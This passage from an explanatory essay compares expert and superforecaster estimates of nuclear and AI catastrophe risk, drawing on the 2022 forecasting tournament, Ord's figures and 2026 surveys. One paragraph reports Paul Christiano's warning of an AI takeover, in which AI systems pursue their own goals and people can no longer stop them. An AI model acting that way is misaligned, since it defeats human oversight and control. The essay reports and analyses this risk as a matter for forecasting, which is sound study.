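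Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky denied. He proposed conventional force to uphold an international agreement, even against a country that might respond with nuclear weapons. Unlike Hendrycks and his co-authors, he did not think it mattered much who built the AI, so his ban would also apply to the countries enforcing it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the policy adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, and that one such war in ten would end humanity's prospects. The policy then adds 250 million expected deaths and 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. To be worthwhile, it must lower the chance of extinction from AI by more than about three percentage points if we count deaths among the eight billion people now alive, or by more than half a point if we count existential risk. Someone who puts the AI risk at 1% could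 therefore reject the policy by the first measure and accept it by the second. Yudkowsky's estimate is high enough to justify the policy by both measures if the ban works.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to the estimate itself, arguing in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that predictions of an AI catastrophe are not testable and that people were using them to justify measures that could cause enormous violence. This is a fair warning about acting on extreme forecasts, but it would also rule out precautions against any unprecedented disaster. The objection is strongest against airstrikes, which would certainly kill people, and much weaker against an agreement that countries join voluntarily.

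The ban might also be hard to enforce. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but are very unsure how bad life would be if a rival won the AI race. Most governments would therefore find it hard to risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's victory, and others might not believe their threats to do so. A government that did not share Yudkowsky's fears would also see an airstrike on its data centre as an ordinary act of war, and would have the usual reasons to retaliate.

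## What forecasters say about nuclear and AI risk

Whether Yudkowsky's ban would be worth a risk of nuclear war depends on how likely each disaster is. Researchers have asked hundreds of people for these estimates, most thoroughly in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of Clancy's figures on engineered pandemics. Most groups of forecasters think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction this century, but they disagree about which is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

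### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

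The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The nuclear figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and the AI figures from Hadshar. All are median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

| Group | Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
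|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 4% | 2.13% | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% | 5 |
| Experts on each subject | Catastrophe | 8% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Experts on each subject | Extinction | 0.55% | 3% | 5.5 |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everybody. The experts ranked AI first on both measures. The experts' ratios are less reliable because they compare estimates from two different groups, 13 nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists, and people who study a danger may have chosen it because it worried them.

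The ranking changes because forecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe would usually leave survivors. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests they expected roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. Many participants expected people in the Southern Hemisphere and in remote places to survive a nuclear war. Sceptics made a similar point about AI, arguing that it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Those who were more worried replied that AI could attack in many ways and might need to succeed only once.

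The ranking also depends on the period. This table shows AI risk divided by nuclear risk for each date in the tournament, so a figure below 1 means forecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater danger.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Experts, catastrophe | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
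| Experts, extinction | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |

So in 2022 both groups agreed with Vinge that nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe in the next few years. They expected AI to become relatively more dangerous later.

The superforecasters also put the total risk from all causes at about 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. Nuclear weapons account for 44% of the catastrophic risk but only 7% of the extinction risk. Engineered diseases hardly affect the comparison, since the superforecasters gave them a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. By these estimates, later technologies dwarf nuclear weapons in their share of extinction risk but not of catastrophic risk.

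### Why debate changed few minds

The organisers hoped that participants would persuade each other, and paid them to try. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal article on the tournament, that four months of discussion had moved neither side much. They suggested that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

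The format may have contributed. One participant, commenting online on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who often took more than a week to reply.

In a later project, participants had more time but still reached little agreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Twenty-two people from opposite ends of the debate each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger thought that by the end they understood each other's arguments well. The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups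 closer together, but even the most informative one was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%. The worried group thought there was a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very severe decline in human population or wellbeing within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous, so evidence that it is advancing faster than expected should matter a great deal to the sceptics.

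Forecasters' estimates also partly reflect their general outlook. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease too. Someone who thinks society is fragile will probably see danger in all three. Comparisons between risks are somewhat more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, because general pessimism raises both sides of the comparison.

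### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

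This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, and their own answers suggest by how much. Among the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate during the tournament of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. When they were asked in the survey to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1%, about 14 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

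The experts did better on mathematics, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-term record were as worried about the long term as the others. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule does well on slow trends and rare events, which most of the questions were about, but it would be useless for predicting a sudden disaster.

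Forecasters cannot build a track record on extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving AI until 2100 is 99.6% if the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% is right, and 97% if the experts' estimate of 3% is right. These chances are so similar that people alive in 2100 would still not know which group had been closer.

Very small probabilities are also difficult to put into words or numbers. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes wide disagreement even among eight forecasters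 with excellent records. In March 2022, they estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, and their highest answer was four million times their lowest.

The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed were probably unusually interested in existential risk.

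### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord gave the most widely quoted estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. His estimates for individual causes were 10% for AI, about 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. On these estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and nuclear war accounts for less than 1% of the total risk.

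Ord's nuclear estimate is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his AI estimate is 26 times theirs. They therefore differ on the gap between AI and nuclear risk almost entirely because they differ on how dangerous AI is. The comparison is rough because Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, while the tournament counted only extinction. His broader definition should make both of his figures higher.

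Ord and the superforecasters disagree more sharply about biology. Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered diseases to cause extinction. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could therefore use Ord's figures, but not the superforecasters', to argue that later technologies dwarf the nuclear threat.

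These numbers can also go into Binder's model of when to launch superintelligence. Ord's nuclear estimate and the superforecasters' both come to roughly 0.001% a year. At that rate, the best wait is 69 years in the earlier example, where the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. The nuclear experts' higher estimate shortens the wait to about 50 years, and adding Ord's figure for engineered pandemics to his figure for nuclear war shortens it to 34. Nuclear extinction is not a reason to hurry under any of these estimates, though a much greater risk of permanent collapse would be.

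Ord's 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* described how four of the risks had changed since he wrote the book. He thought that climate risk had fallen, and that some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI while others had lowered them. He thought that nuclear risk had risen because of greater tension between states, a possible new arms race and a collapse in funding for nuclear safety work. Even if the nuclear risk had tripled, his original figure for AI would still be more than 30 times as high.

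### The nuclear forecasts since 2022

The largest survey of nuclear specialists used a much lower threshold. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. In a sample of the American public, the figure was 10%.

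The superforecasters' answer in the 2024 survey is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, or about 1.3% over 20 years at a steady rate. The catastrophe in the tournament would have to kill 80 times as many people as the one in the 2024 survey, so it should have been less likely. The two surveys had different respondents and took place at different times, but the mismatch shows that a gap of about a percentage point between such forecasts may mean very little.

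The experts had clearer views about what would change the risk. They thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple it and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. They gave the invasion a 25% chance by 2030. They thought six policies together, including a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis, would halve the risk, but they gave that network only a 15% chance of being built.

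The median forecast did not change when Williams and colleagues asked about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, a question that bears directly on whether AI will undermine deterrence. This result fits Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that a better chance of finding submarines would not be enough to make an attack attractive. But the question covered a 20-year period and did not describe a world in which one country had a large lead in AI.

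In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, since a 20% chance of an attack leaves an 80% chance of none.

Two developments in 2026 suggest that the danger has grown since these surveys. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The more worried participants in the 2024 survey often mentioned the weakening of arms control. They knew when the treaty was due to end, so their forecasts may have partly allowed for it.

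In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. A board of experts decides the setting by considering climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons, and the clock does not show how much of the danger is nuclear. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the board could respond. The 2026 setting is evidence that informed people think the world has become more dangerous, but it does not correspond to any particular chance of disaster, so it cannot be used to calculate a hazard rate.

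### The AI forecasts of late 2026

Estimates for AI have changed much faster. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median was 10% for a narrower question about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, although the first question already covered that case. This inconsistency is another reason not to take the exact figures too seriously.

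By late 2026 some leading specialists were giving comparable or higher figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is over 300 times the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for the period to 2050.

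Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a similar warning in November. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Many people might die, but he considered a takeover a disaster even if nobody did. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

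Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that two months earlier Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. The nuclear experts' estimate of 5% by 2045 is equivalent to about 0.75% over three years, so his three-year figure is about 20 times theirs, and the outcome could be permanent. Christiano stressed that he had no model or set of past cases to calculate from, and that any number was a subjective opinion. He and Hubinger know the technology unusually well, but newspapers report their estimates partly because the numbers are alarming, so these estimates cannot replace a survey.

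Part of the alarm comes from new forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was the evaluation group METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

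The same group, the AI Futures Project, had moved its forecast in the opposite direction at the start of the year. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported that the group's new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. By spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward one member's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but such large swings within a year suggest the November dates could move again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that superintelligence might arrive in 2027, but put the chance that AI could replace human AI researchers that year at somewhat under 50%.

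These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires judging whether developers can control such systems, which is the question the sceptics and the worried have disagreed on all along.

### If superintelligence arrives first

Early superintelligence would also change the nuclear forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' median estimates imply a catastrophe risk of 0.11% or 0.12% a year, whether the period ends in 2030, 2050 or 2100. At that nearly constant rate, more than half of the 8% risk they forecast by 2100 comes after 2050.

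That assumption fails if superintelligence arrives much earlier. Suppose it appears at the end of 2035 and ends the nuclear danger, either by making peace or by destroying humanity. The nuclear risk over the nine years from late 2026 would then total about 1% at the experts' rate. Nuclear weapons would account for a much smaller share of the century's risk, even though they had become no safer. But if rivalry over AI made nuclear risk ten times as high in each of the last three of those years, the total would be about 4%.

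The worried group in Karger's later project also said that a war between major powers before 2030 would greatly raise their estimate of AI risk. He suggested that this was because governments at war would invest more in AI. Some participants in the 2022 tournament listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. A nuclear war started by an AI would count towards both totals, so the forecasts do not fully separate the two dangers.
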